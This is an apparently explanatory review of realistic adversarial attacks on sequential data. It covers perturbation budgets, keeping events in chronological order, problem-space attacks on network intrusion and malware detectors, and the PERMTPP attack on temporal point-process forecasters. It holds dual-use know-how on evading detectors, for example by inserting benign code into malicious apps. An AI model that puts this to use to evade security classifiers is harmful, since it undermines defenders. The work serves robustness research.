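# Realistic adversarial examples for sequential data: chronological order, perturbation budgets and distance measures

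## What is an adversarial example for a sequence, and why can unrestricted changes make an impossible one?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. According to *NetDiffuser* (2026), the term comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give a wrong answer. Early work was mostly on images, but researchers have since turned to models that process sensor measurements, transactions, network traffic and the paths of cars. These inputs are often sequences, and the order or timing of their entries carries much of the meaning. Attacks built for images run on such data with little adaptation, but they often output a sequence that no sensor, network or car could have produced.

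An attack on a model $f$ adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an original input $x$ with correct label $y$, and succeeds if $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. With no limit on $\delta$ this is trivial, since the attacker could swap in a different input altogether. The test designer therefore defines a perturbation set, which contains all the altered inputs that the stated constraints allow. The usual constraint is a budget $\epsilon$, a cap on how much the attack may change. Most commonly, no single number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, meaning 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the range of each input.

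To find a good $\delta$, most attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient gives, for every entry of the input, the direction in which a small change raises it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one returns to the nearest point of the perturbation set:

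$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(x^{k}, y))\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a point back to the nearest allowed point. In the standard version, $\Pi$ enforces only the budget and the range of each entry.

PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't have them, and either queries the model and observes its outputs or attacks a substitute model and hopes the same examples also fool the original. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, add an intermediate gray-box setting, where the attacker may know the model's structure or which features it uses. They consider white-box access to a network intrusion detector highly unlikely because its owner builds it in a secure setting. Researchers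 still use white-box attacks to test the worst case.

### Three kinds of sequence

A time series is a sequence of values recorded at successive, usually evenly spaced, times. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, treat one as a table with $n$ channels and $T$ time steps. Under their definition, $X_{adv}$ is an adversarial example of $X$ if the model labels the two differently and $DIST(X_{adv}, X) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is now the budget and $DIST$ is whatever distance measure the researcher picks.

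An event sequence is a list of events in time order, each with a timestamp and a mark, which is the event's type. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, write it as pairs $(t_i, c_i)$ with $t_{i-1} < t_i$. The models they attack use the events so far to predict when the next one will come and what mark it will have, so a successful attack causes a wrong forecast rather than a wrong label. An evolving graph, such as a network of accounts that gain and lose links, is also an event sequence if each change to a link counts as an event.

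The symbols in a string come from a fixed alphabet and have an order but no timestamps. Examples include text and the list of system calls that a program makes.

### What noise does to four events

The event sequence A at 1.0, B at 2.0, C at 2.3 and A at 5.0 has gaps of 1.0, 0.3 and 2.7 between events.

Now suppose an attack can move each timestamp independently by up to 0.4, and it shifts the four times by −0.2, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. Every shift is within the budget, but the new times are 0.8, 2.3, 2.2 and 5.4, so B now happens after C. If the program keeps the list in its old order, the gap between B and C is −0.1, which is impossible for consecutive events. A model that takes the logarithm of each gap can't process it, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. If the program sorts the list first, the result is A, C, B, A. This is a well-formed sequence, but B and C have changed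 places, which is impossible in some processes. For example, a reply can't come before the message it answers.

The size of the noise is a poor guide to whether the order of events will change. Adding 3.0 to all four times leaves the order and every gap unchanged, although each timestamp moves by more than seven times the budget. Chakraborty and colleagues make the general point that large but nearly constant noise preserves the order, while a small change to one event's time can swap it with its neighbour. In the example, B and C can move towards each other, so any budget above 0.15 lets them cross. The last A could move by a whole unit either way without passing another event.

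Timestamps can also collide. Suppose the recorder divides time into slots of 0.25 and stores at most one event in each. B is in the slot from 2.00 to 2.25, and C is in the slot from 2.25 to 2.50. If an attacker moves B 0.3 later, both events fall in the same slot, and the recorder could not have produced the resulting sequence.

Unrestricted changes can also produce marks that don't exist. A neural network needs numerical input, so programmers usually encode the three marks as A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), which is known as one-hot encoding. A gradient step with a budget of 0.1 may turn B into (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). The model can still process this vector, but it doesn't represent any mark in the alphabet. Rounding it gives back B, which removes the perturbation. With a budget of 0.6, a step in the same direction yields (0.6, 0.4, 0.6), which rounds to (1, 0, 1), or A and C at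 once.

In a time series, changes that look fine at each point can make the differences between neighbouring values unrealistic. For example, a car's position might be sampled every half second, with a budget of 1 metre per sample. An attack that shifts three successive positions forward, back and forward by the full metre adds 4 metres to their second difference. Dividing by the square of the half second gives an added acceleration of 16 metres per second squared, over one and a half times the acceleration of free fall.

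Whoever runs the model can filter out many of these sequences with a few lines of code before they reach it. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* that some industrial control systems already check, alongside the learned detector, whether sensor and actuator values satisfy physical relations that always hold in normal operation.

### Why pictures rarely have this problem

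A digital image is a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, and changing any pixel slightly within that range produces another image. No rule ties one pixel to the next, so an attack can change each one separately and clip it to the range. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) excludes images from its experiments for this reason, calling them "devoid of constraints". *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) traces the habit of ignoring rules to influential papers that demonstrated their attacks on images, with the unstated assumption that an adversary can alter every input arbitrarily and independently.

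Valid sequences fill much less of the space around them. Four timestamps drawn at random from an interval have a 1 in 24 chance of being in increasing order, and ten have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance. Small enough changes to the timestamps keep the events in order, but even tiny changes can break a rule that requires exact equality. For example, the entries of a one-hot symbol must add up to exactly 1. In the loan data of Simonetto and colleagues, a fixed formula determines the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term. Changing these four numbers independently almost always breaks the formula, however small the changes. A smaller perturbation budget therefore helps keep B and C in order, but doesn't help keep the instalment consistent with the formula.

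### Three meanings of "realistic"

An attack can be called realistic in three senses. The altered sequence may be *possible*, meaning that the process that generates such data could have generated it. It may be *producible*, meaning that the attacker could create it with the access they have. Or it may be *label-preserving*, meaning that the correct answer hasn't changed, so the model's new answer is a mistake.

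Suppose A is a login to a bank account, B is a password change and C is a payment. Times are in hours, and the correct label is "account takeover".

Deleting B, the password change, leaves a login at 1.0, a payment at 2.3 and a login at 5.0. Such a log is possible, and banks see many like it every day. But the thief cannot erase a password change from the bank's records, and without it the log is an ordinary customer's, so "takeover" is no longer the right answer.

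An insider who can write to the file that carries logs to the model could fill it with times that run backwards and symbols that are each one third A, one third B and one third C. Although she can write such a record, no account activity could leave one. Because the record describes no activity, it has no correct label to preserve.

Finally, in the earlier noisy version, the gap from B to C was −0.1. An analyst would ignore the timestamp and still see a login, a new password and a payment, so the label would not change. But the log is impossible, and a thief working through the bank's website cannot produce it.

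Published attacks differ in which of these requirements they enforce. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) assumes the attacker must drive a real car exactly along the computed path, so it limits speed and acceleration. These limits address both whether the path is possible and whether the attacker can produce it. Belkhouja and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the altered series keeps its true label. In their experiments, the straight-line distance between a series and its slightly perturbed version was sometimes greater than the distance between series from two different classes.

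### The model's inputs and the object behind them

So far the attack has edited the sequence itself, but many models take as input numbers that a program has computed from the sequence. Attacking those numbers adds a difficulty, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes in a form that later work on constrained attacks still cites. The real objects (programs, documents, network captures) are in the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a vector of numbers $x = \varphi(z)$ in the feature space, and the model receives only $x$. The difficulty is that PGD changes $x$, while the attacker has to deliver an object $z$.

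Suppose a model takes as input three features of the four events: their number (4), the mean gap (1.33) and the shortest gap (0.3). With a budget of 0.6, PGD might produce a mean gap of 0.73 and a shortest gap of 0.9. No sequence matches this vector, because the shortest gap can't be longer than the mean. Other vectors match many sequences. Pierazzi and colleagues, following earlier authors, call the task of finding a real object for a desired vector the inverse feature-mapping problem.

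Real edits also change features the attacker didn't mean to change. If she wants a mean gap of 1.0, she can get it by inserting another A at 3.0, but this also raises the number of events to 5. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so an edit $T$ meant to add $\delta$ yields $\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$. The $\eta$ term follows no gradient, so it may help the attack or ruin it, and the attacker often can't tell which in advance.

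Pierazzi and colleagues ask the designer of an attack to state four constraints:

- which edits are available to the attacker, such as adding parts but never removing them
- what the edited object must still do, verified by tests
- whether it would look plausible to a person who inspects it
- whether it survives the cleaning that data undergo before they reach the model

The last of these matters for sequences because a system that sorts its log by time corrects a negative time gap before the model sees it, and one that drops duplicates may delete an event the attacker added.

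They also prove two results about when a problem-space attack exists. It exists only if some feature-space attack succeeds under the constraints that the real object imposes on the features. It certainly exists if, in addition, the attacker knows edits that can change the features by any allowed amount, as with an image, where an attacker can set each pixel independently. By the first result, a proof that no feature-space attack succeeds under these constraints would also rule out attacks on real objects. Searching for such an attack and not finding one is much weaker evidence.

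Their own demonstration used a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They took working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones. They only added code, to keep the malicious function intact. The resulting apps evaded a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, and each took minutes to make.

### Learning the rules from recorded traffic

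Altering real objects takes a lot of work, and the edits have to be worked out again for every domain. The method of Vitorino and colleagues, published in 2022, stays in feature space and derives the rules from observed data. An example is *valid* if it obeys the structure of the domain, such as a communication protocol. It is *coherent* if it also keeps the characteristics of its class, so that an altered cyber-attack could still do harm. In the terms used above, validity concerns what is possible, and coherence comes close to preserving the label.

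Two patterns determine how features change. The interval pattern records the smallest and largest value of a numerical feature for each class, moves the feature by a random 10 to 30 per cent of that interval, and keeps the result within it. The combination pattern records which categorical values occur together in real flows (each flow is one conversation between two machines) and replaces a combination with another that has already occurred. The user can lock features that must not change, such as the port and the protocol.

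Vitorino and colleagues compared this with two attacks from image research, JSMA and OnePixel, which alter only a few inputs. They tested both on a randomly chosen flow from a Slowloris attack, which clogs a web server by holding connections open. JSMA assigned the flow to destination ports 80 and 88 at once. It also set the flag that ends a connection, and OnePixel set the reset flag, both of which defeat the purpose of Slowloris. On a second flow, JSMA combined two protocols, TCP and ICMP, and both attacks gave the connection two states. A real flow can have only one destination port, one protocol and one connection state.

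Their own method avoided those errors, but the published figures for the altered Slowloris flow are inconsistent. If the times are in microseconds, the original flow lasted 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, which gives 9 packets. Nine packets have eight gaps, and eight gaps of 13.6 seconds add up to 109 seconds, so the original figures are consistent. The altered flow lasts 119 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, which gives about 5 packets, but its mean gap of 19.4 seconds implies about 7, so no real flow could have these figures. The interval pattern changes each number separately, so it doesn't enforce the rule that gaps must add up to the duration, which involves several numbers. The method also has no rule about chronological order, because the timestamps were dropped before it was applied.

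Before the attack, a neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) each classified over 99 per cent of the malicious flows in the office-network data correctly. A single round of the attack lowered that rate by about 15 per cent for the neural network and 33 per cent for the random forest, and after 50 rounds both classified few malicious flows correctly. The random forest was much more robust on traffic from connected devices, where its rate levelled off at about 86 per cent.

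### How often attacks break the rules

Plain budgets are still common. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) caps the change to each feature and claims that this maintains "the semantic validity of network traffic". The four events above show that capping each number does not guarantee this. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) also runs five attacks without domain rules, but acknowledges that some network features are fixed functions of others and that breaking these relationships produces "records no real flow could generate".

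Several groups have measured how often attacks produce impossible examples, mostly on network data in which each flow is already a single row of summary numbers. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82 per cent of the adversarial examples from established attacks broke the rules of their domain. They learned the rules from data by starting with every rule that could be written down and removing each one that some real record violated. A false rule can survive this procedure if the dataset lacks counterexamples, which would inflate the count, so they tried to guard against this by looking for the most permissive set of rules they could learn. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, wrote their rules by hand, from protocol knowledge and the one-hot encoding, and ran seven attacks on NSL-KDD, a standard set of labelled network connections. Up to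 80.3 per cent of the resulting examples were invalid. PGD and FGSM did badly because they alter every feature, and neither produced any valid examples against one of the more complex networks.

Grini and colleagues conclude from figures like these that invalid examples overstate the models' real vulnerability. Simonetto and colleagues show why this conclusion can be wrong. They attacked neural networks trained on loan applications and on botnet traffic, and counted separately how often an attack obeyed the domain rules within its budget, how often it fooled the model, and how often it did both with the same example.

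| Data | Attack | Obeys rules (%) | Fools model (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver repairs the rules | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loans | PGD with a penalty for broken rules | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans | Evolutionary search | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | PGD, then a solver repairs the rules | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
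| Botnet | PGD with a penalty for broken rules | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | Evolutionary search | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

In the botnet rows, the model has no robustness when judged by plain PGD, but appears fully robust once the invalid examples are discarded. The evolutionary search, which starts from valid copies of the original and includes the rules among its goals from the first step, succeeds every time. Filtering the output of an attack that ignores the rules therefore measures the attack's failure to produce valid examples as much as the model's robustness. Repairing the examples afterwards does no better here, because the repaired examples no longer fool the model.

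Later work also found that robustness to unconstrained attacks is a poor proxy for robustness to attacks that must obey the domain's rules. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested over 200 models and found no relation between the two among models with ordinary training. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports misclassification rates above 95 per cent for attacks that obey the rules, and about 50 per cent when the adversary controls just five random features.

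Counts of impossible examples are harder to find for data that are still sequences when the model reads them. The best come from vehicle trajectories. *SA-Attack* (2024) checked the paths produced by an earlier search-based attack and found that about 10 per cent exceeded the acceleration limit. That is far below 80 per cent, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because the earlier attack was not naive PGD and an acceleration limit allows a range of values, while a one-hot code allows only exact ones. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) notes that virtually all earlier attacks limit only how far each point may move, and finds that keeping a path drivable can dramatically reduce the prediction error an attack causes.

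## How is chronological order kept when an attack moves timestamps?

Chakraborty and colleagues attack forecasting models called marked temporal point processes. A temporal point process is a probability model of when events happen, and a marked one also models each event's type. Statisticians fitted such models to telephone calls and earthquakes long before neural networks were used for some of this modelling (Zhou, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Advances in Temporal Point Processes*).

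The central quantity is the conditional intensity, the rate at which events are expected at time $t$ given the history $\mathcal{H}_t$ of everything before $t$. *Flexible Intensities Matter* (2026) defines it as the limit of the probability of an event in a short interval starting at $t$, divided by the interval's length, as that length shrinks to zero. If the intensity is 0.8 per hour, the chance of an event in the next 0.01 hours is about 0.008. In a marked process, each mark has its own intensity, and the total intensity is their sum. *Structured Neural Marked Point Processes for Interpretable Event Interaction Modeling* (2026) defines the probability of each mark as its share of the total intensity. For example, if logins, password changes and payments have intensities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 at some moment, an event at that moment is a payment with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent.

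In a Hawkes process, a standard example, every event raises the intensity for a while:

$$\lambda^*(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

Suppose we ignore the marks of the four events in the running example (A at 1.0, B at 2.0, C at 2.3 and A at 5.0) and set $\mu = 0.2$ and $\phi(s) = 0.8e^{-s}$. The intensity is 0.20 at the first A and 0.49 at B. It is 1.01 at C, because A and B are both recent, and 0.31 at the last A.

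The log-likelihood measures how well a model accounts for a whole sequence:

$$\log p = \sum_i \log \lambda^*(t_i) - \int_0^T \lambda^*(t)\,dt$$

The sum is large when the intensity was high at the event times. The integral, which is subtracted from it, is the total number of events the model expected. For the four events the sum is −3.48 and the integral up to 5.0 is 3.29, so the log-likelihood is −6.77. With marks, each $\lambda^*(t_i)$ becomes the intensity of the mark that occurred. These models normally assume that two events never happen at the same time, and Yan notes in *Recent Advance in Temporal Point Process* (2019) that such a coincidence has likelihood 0. The order constraint therefore requires timestamps to increase strictly.

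Neural point processes replace $\phi$ with a network. Recurrent versions keep a summary of the history, called the hidden state, and update it at each event. The model in *Transformer Hawkes Process* (2020), which Chakraborty and colleagues attacked, uses attention instead, so the summary at each event is a weighted combination of the events up to that one.

### Why a swap makes the output jump

Suppose a recurrent model halves its hidden state at every event, then adds 1 for a B or 3 for a C. Starting from 0, B followed by C gives states of 1 and 3.5, while C followed by B gives 3 and 2.5. If the state does not change between events, an attacker can move B from 2.0 towards 2.3 without changing the final state of 3.5. Once B passes C, even by a millisecond, the final state becomes 2.5.

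*Learning Without Clocks* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model's state jumps when two events swap order, unless their updates commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order, as adding 1 and adding 3 do. No rule for handling exact ties removes the jump, and training on jittered timestamps can shrink it only by pushing the updates towards commuting. Even with commuting updates, the final state can depend on order because the state also changes between events, but this effect shrinks in proportion to the time between the two events.

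They also derive a bound that holds for any model. If the output must differ by a margin $m$ between the two orders of events that are $\delta$ apart, it must be able to change at a rate of at least $m/(2\delta)$ as timestamps move. For a margin of 1, that rate is 1.7 per hour for the 0.3-hour gap between B and C, and 167 per hour for a gap of 0.003 hours. A defender therefore can't train away all sensitivity to small timing changes without losing information about the order of close events.

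The jump theorem concerns models that update a state event by event, so it does not directly cover attention models. The jump has a simpler cause in attention models, because the second summary covers A and B before the swap and A and C after it. Chakraborty and colleagues call this abrupt change in the summary one of the two main difficulties in attacking such models.

The likelihood can jump when two events swap order, even in a plain Hawkes process, where the effects of past events add up. Suppose a password change raises the intensity of payments from 0.5 to 1.3, while a payment leaves the intensity of password changes at 0.5. When the password change comes just before the payment, the two events contribute a factor of 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 to the likelihood. When it comes just after, they contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the log-likelihood drops by 0.96 at the instant they swap.

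PGD does not account for this, because the gradient with B at 2.29 only describes how the loss changes while B stays before C. It contains no information about the loss at 2.31. A gradient attack may still push B past C, but only by accident.

### Four ways to keep the order

Suppose an attack tries to move B from 2.0 to 2.5, past C, which is at 2.3. Four simple methods each return a different valid sequence.

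| Method | Result | Can events change places? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap every shift at 0.14 | A 1.0, B 2.14, C 2.3, A 5.0 | No |
| Lengthen the gap before B by 0.5 | A 1.0, B 2.5, C 2.8, A 5.5 | No |
| Project, with a minimum gap of 0.02 | A 1.0, B 2.39, C 2.41, A 5.0 | No |
| Sort again | A 1.0, C 2.3, B 2.5, A 5.0 | Yes |

The cap works because two neighbours that each move by less than half the gap between them can't meet. But the closest pair, B and C, sets the limit of 0.15 for every event, including the last A, which has far more room. In long sequences the cap becomes tiny. If events arrive at random at a constant rate, the smallest of 500 gaps is on average one five-hundredth of the mean gap, so each event can move by only about a thousandth of the mean gap. Giving each event its own limits, half the distance to its neighbour on either side, loosens this restriction. C could then move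 1.35 later but still less than 0.15 earlier.

An attack that changes the gaps between events instead of their timestamps keeps the order as long as every gap stays positive. Attacks commonly ensure this by altering the logarithm of each gap, since any real number is the logarithm of some positive gap. Changing gaps also suits recurrent models that take the gaps as input. But each change carries forward to all later events, so lengthening the gap before B also moves C and the last A. In a sequence of 500 events, adding 0.01 to every gap moves the last event by about 5, so a budget on gaps limits the attack differently from a budget on timestamps. To move only B later, the attacker has to lengthen the gap before it and shorten the gap after it by the same amount, which means B cannot move past C.

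After the attack takes its step, projection replaces the result with the nearest sequence in chronological order. For timestamps with a squared-distance measure, this is isotonic regression. The usual algorithm goes through the list and, wherever a value is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. It then keeps merging blocks until no value is lower than the one before it. Here 1.0, 2.5, 2.3, 5.0 becomes 1.0, 2.4, 2.4, 5.0. B and C each move by 0.1, for a total squared distance of 0.02, whereas moving only C up to 2.5 would give 0.04.

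That result is a tie, which violates the order constraint. There is no nearest strictly increasing sequence, because a closer one always exists. For example, 2.399 and 2.401 are closer than 2.39 and 2.41. The designer therefore has to pick a minimum gap $g$, perhaps the resolution of the clock. Subtracting 0, $g$, $2g$ and $3g$ from the four times, projecting as before and adding the same amounts back gives the nearest sequence with gaps of at least $g$. With $g = 0.02$, B moves to 2.39 and C to 2.41.

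If an attack moves timestamps by at most $\epsilon$, isotonic projection also keeps each timestamp within $\epsilon$ of its original value $t_i$, which makes the projection easy to combine with PGD. If every entry of one list is at most the matching entry of another, this remains true after both are projected. The latest allowed times, $t_i + \epsilon$, are already in order, so projection leaves them unchanged and no event can end up later than its limit. The same argument covers the earliest allowed times. It also holds with a minimum gap between events, as long as the original gaps were at least that wide.

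These three methods all search within the original order. Only sorting again lets B and C change places, but the designer then has to separate any equal times and add a rule for pairs whose order is fixed, such as a message and its reply. Sorting after each step also doesn't help the attack find the orders that would damage the forecast most, because the gradient carries no information about the swap.

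### Attacks before PERMTPP

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process* (Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler, 2022) tests eight attacks on two recurrent point-process models without marks. Its motivating example is crime forecasting, where someone can mislead the police's model by reporting a crime that never happened. Six of the attacks are FGSM and its variants, including PGD and a version that moves only the two events with the largest and smallest gradients. The other two drop the first event and insert a new one, either at a random time or at a time that gradient steps then adjust.

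The printed formulas contain no order constraint. They limit how far values move or clip them to the range of the original sequence, and neither stops neighbouring events from crossing. One test set had 100,000 events simulated from the Hawkes process used above, with $\mu = 0.2$ and kicks of 0.8, and the budget was 0.1. The intensity in that process is at least 1.0 immediately after every event, so at least 17 per cent of gaps are shorter than 0.2. If the attack moves timestamps, each of these pairs can cross within the budget. If it changes the gaps instead, some short gaps can turn negative under the iterative attacks, which have no floor at zero.

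The insertion attack has a more obvious problem because its pseudocode draws the new event's time and list position separately. In the running example, it could drop the first A and put an event at time 4.1 in front of B at 2.0. Unless the software sorts the list at some point, most of the attack's starting sequences are out of order.

Khorshidi and colleagues found that iterated FGSM did the most damage overall when the attacker had the model's parameters, and that single-step attacks transferred better to other models. They also concluded that the mean absolute error of the predicted times was the least informative of their measures. In her dissertation, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Mechanisms to Improve Robustness*, Khorshidi claims that attacks turned the Hawkes process from sub-critical to super-critical, where each event triggers more than one further event on average and activity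 grows without limit.

The parameters in the 2022 paper only weakly support this. With the paper's kernel, each event triggers $\alpha$ others on average. This number rises from 0.874 in the test set to 1.00 under the gradient attacks, which reaches the boundary but does not cross it. But the paper defines the ratio as $\alpha/\beta$, which falls from 0.96 to 0.77.

*Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-Based Data* (2022) also shifts the timestamps of events and adds new ones. Event-based data is an alternative to ordinary images for fast-moving scenes.

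Chakraborty and colleagues describe their attack, PERMTPP, as the first on marked temporal point processes. The claim is defensible if it covers only marked processes, since Khorshidi and colleagues worked without marks in their 2022 paper. But Chakraborty and colleagues do not cite that paper, and they took all their rival attacks from work on images and ordinary time series, so they did not test whether PERMTPP beats methods already designed for point processes.

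### Choosing the order first

PERMTPP treats the order of events as something to attack. The adversary has a model, which may be the target itself or a substitute, and looks for an altered history $\mathcal{H}'$ from which that model predicts the *original* next events badly. In symbols, the attack minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\log \lambda(t_i \mid \mathcal{H}') - \int_{t'_{i-1}}^{t_i} \lambda(\tau \mid \mathcal{H}')\,d\tau + \log m(c_i \mid \mathcal{H}')\Big]$$

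where $m$ is the model's probability for a mark. The sum is the log-likelihood of what really happened, given a falsified past.

Moving timestamps and seeing what order results would run into the jumps described above. So the attack picks an order $\pi$ first, then adds noise $\epsilon$ that puts the timestamps into that order:

$$t_{\pi_i} + \epsilon_i < t_{\pi_{i+1}} + \epsilon_{i+1}, \qquad t_{\pi_1} + \epsilon_1 > 0$$

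Suppose $\pi$ swaps B and C, so the list becomes A, C, B, A with times 1.0, 2.3, 2.0 and 5.0. For the middle inequality to hold, B's noise must exceed C's by more than 0.3. Moving C to 2.2 and B to 2.3 satisfies this. Once the order is fixed, these inequalities are linear in $\epsilon$, so the second stage is an ordinary continuous problem.

The first stage is hard because there are so many possible orders. A sequence of 41 events, the average length in one of the datasets, has about $3 \times 10^{49}$. Chakraborty and colleagues use a method called Gumbel-Sinkhorn to replace the exact permutation with a soft one that gradients can adjust. A small network compares the summaries of every pair of events and outputs a square matrix of scores $S$. The method computes $\exp(S/\tau)$, then repeatedly divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum. The result approaches a doubly stochastic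 matrix, in which every row and column adds up to 1. An exact permutation is the special case where every entry is 0 or 1.

For B and C alone, with scores of 1 for swapping and 0 for staying put, the matrix at $\tau = 1$ is 73 per cent swap and 27 per cent no swap. Applying it to the times 2.0 and 2.3 gives 2.22 and 2.08. At $\tau = 0.1$ the matrix is over 99.99 per cent swap. Lowering $\tau$ brings the matrix closer to a true permutation, but at very low values the gradient nearly vanishes and the network stops learning.

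A second network, based on attention, takes the softly permuted sequence and outputs the noise for each event. The order inequalities enter as a hinge penalty, which adds up the amounts by which they fail:

$$\rho \sum_i \big[(t_{\pi_i} + \epsilon_i) - (t_{\pi_{i+1}} + \epsilon_{i+1})\big]_+$$

The bracket $[\cdot]_+$ is zero when its content is negative. A similar term covers the requirement that the first time be positive. If the attack swaps B and C and adds no noise, the sum is 0.3. Chakraborty and colleagues train both networks on many sequences at once, using a single objective that combines the likelihood, the penalty and a distance term. The trained networks can then alter a new sequence without a new search.

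A penalty discourages out-of-order timestamps but does not guarantee a valid sequence. Training will leave timestamps out of order wherever the damage to the forecast outweighs the penalty. Even if some penalty weight removed every violation in training, the attack could still put timestamps out of order in new sequences. Ties are not penalized, because the hinge is zero when two times are equal.

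The soft permutation can also blend marks. In the example at $\tau = 1$, the second event is 73 per cent C and 27 per cent B, the same kind of impossible mark that a gradient step produces from a one-hot code. Chakraborty and colleagues do not describe a final step that rounds the matrix, nor do they report how many outputs break the order. Their formal definition of the attacked sequence requires sorted times, so their code may sort before evaluating, but then the final order may not be the one the attack chose.

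A simple repair would be to round the soft matrix to the nearest true permutation, then project the noisy times onto that order by isotonic regression with a minimum gap. If the noise network contributed nothing, the swapped times 2.3 and 2.0 would become 2.14 and 2.16, about the smallest changes that put C before B. It is an open question how much of its strength PERMTPP would keep after this repair.

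### The distance it defines and the one it minimises

To compare an original sequence with an altered one, Chakraborty and colleagues sort the altered events, measure all times from the first event of each sequence, and go through the two lists position by position:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{H}') = \sum_i \Big[\,|(t'_i - t'_1) - (t_i - t_1)| + \rho_c\, \mathbb{I}[c'_i \neq c_i]\,\Big]$$

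The last term adds a fixed penalty $\rho_c$ wherever the marks differ. Yan explains that without marks, pairing the events of two equally long sequences in time order also gives the matching with the lowest total penalty.

Shifting every event by 10 leaves the distance at zero, because only times relative to the first event count. Moving B from 2.0 to 2.5 gives A, C, B, A at 1.0, 2.3, 2.5 and 5.0. The times differ by 0.3 in the second position and 0.2 in the third, and both positions have the wrong mark, so the distance is $0.5 + 2\rho_c$. If B moved by only 0.29, it would stay in front of C and the distance would be 0.29. The distance and the model's output both jump when B passes C, and the size of $\rho_c$ determines how readily the attack swaps events.

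Measuring times from the first event makes sense when a dataset doesn't record when monitoring began. It would be a poor choice for the bank, where shifting every login by ten hours can turn afternoon logins into night ones while the distance stays at zero. It also makes the distance more sensitive to moving the first event than any other. If the first A moves from 1.0 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, all three later events are 0.5 closer to the start, and the distance is 1.5. Moving the last A by the same amount gives a distance of 0.5. In a sequence of 500 events, moving the first one by 0.5 gives a distance of almost 250.

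The distance in the training objective differs from this one, although the paper presents it as a rewriting. It compares raw times without subtracting the first, so shifting the four events by 10 gives a distance of 40 instead of 0, and moving the first A by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 1.5. It also replaces the count of changed marks with $\rho_c$ times one minus the probability that the adversary's model gives to the original mark. If that probability is 0.6, the term is $0.4\rho_c$ even when the attack has changed nothing, so a sequence is at a positive distance from itself. Lowering the probability of the true mark is one of the attack's aims, so the term grows as the attack succeeds and conflicts with the rest of the objective.

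### What PERMTPP achieved

The experiments used four datasets: Taobao shopping with 17 marks, Twitter with 3, household electricity use with 5 and health data with 5. Mean sequence length ranged from 41 events for Twitter to 500 for the health data. The listed totals don't fit the other figures. For Taobao, the paper gives half a million events, but 2,000 sequences with a mean length of 51 contain about 100,000. The attacker and the target both used the transformer model. In the white-box tests, the attacker had access to the target model itself. In most of the black-box tests, the attacker had a model trained on the same data from a different random seed, which is far more than most outsiders would have.

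Chakraborty and colleagues compared the attack with PGD, a version of PGD with momentum called MI-FGSM, and two attacks made for time series, RTS-D and RTS-P. None of these four has a setting that controls the distance directly, so the researchers could not make the distances exactly equal and kept them within 10 per cent of one another. They measured the average error in the predicted time and the percentage of marks predicted correctly. A good attack raises the error and lowers the percentage.

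| Data | Measure | No attack | Best rival, black-box | PERMTPP, black-box | Best rival, white-box | PERMTPP, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | Time error | 0.973 | 1.013 | 1.383 | 1.309 | 1.350 |
| Twitter | Time error | 0.082 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.187 | 0.120 |
| Electricity | Time error | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| Health | Time error | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.123 | 0.155 | 0.230 |
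| Taobao | Marks correct (%) | 43.70 | 19.20 | 15.97 | 18.43 | 9.21 |
| Twitter | Marks correct (%) | 60.45 | 58.78 | 56.56 | 58.90 | 55.84 |
| Electricity | Marks correct (%) | 92.95 | 92.86 | 91.87 | 92.78 | 87.96 |
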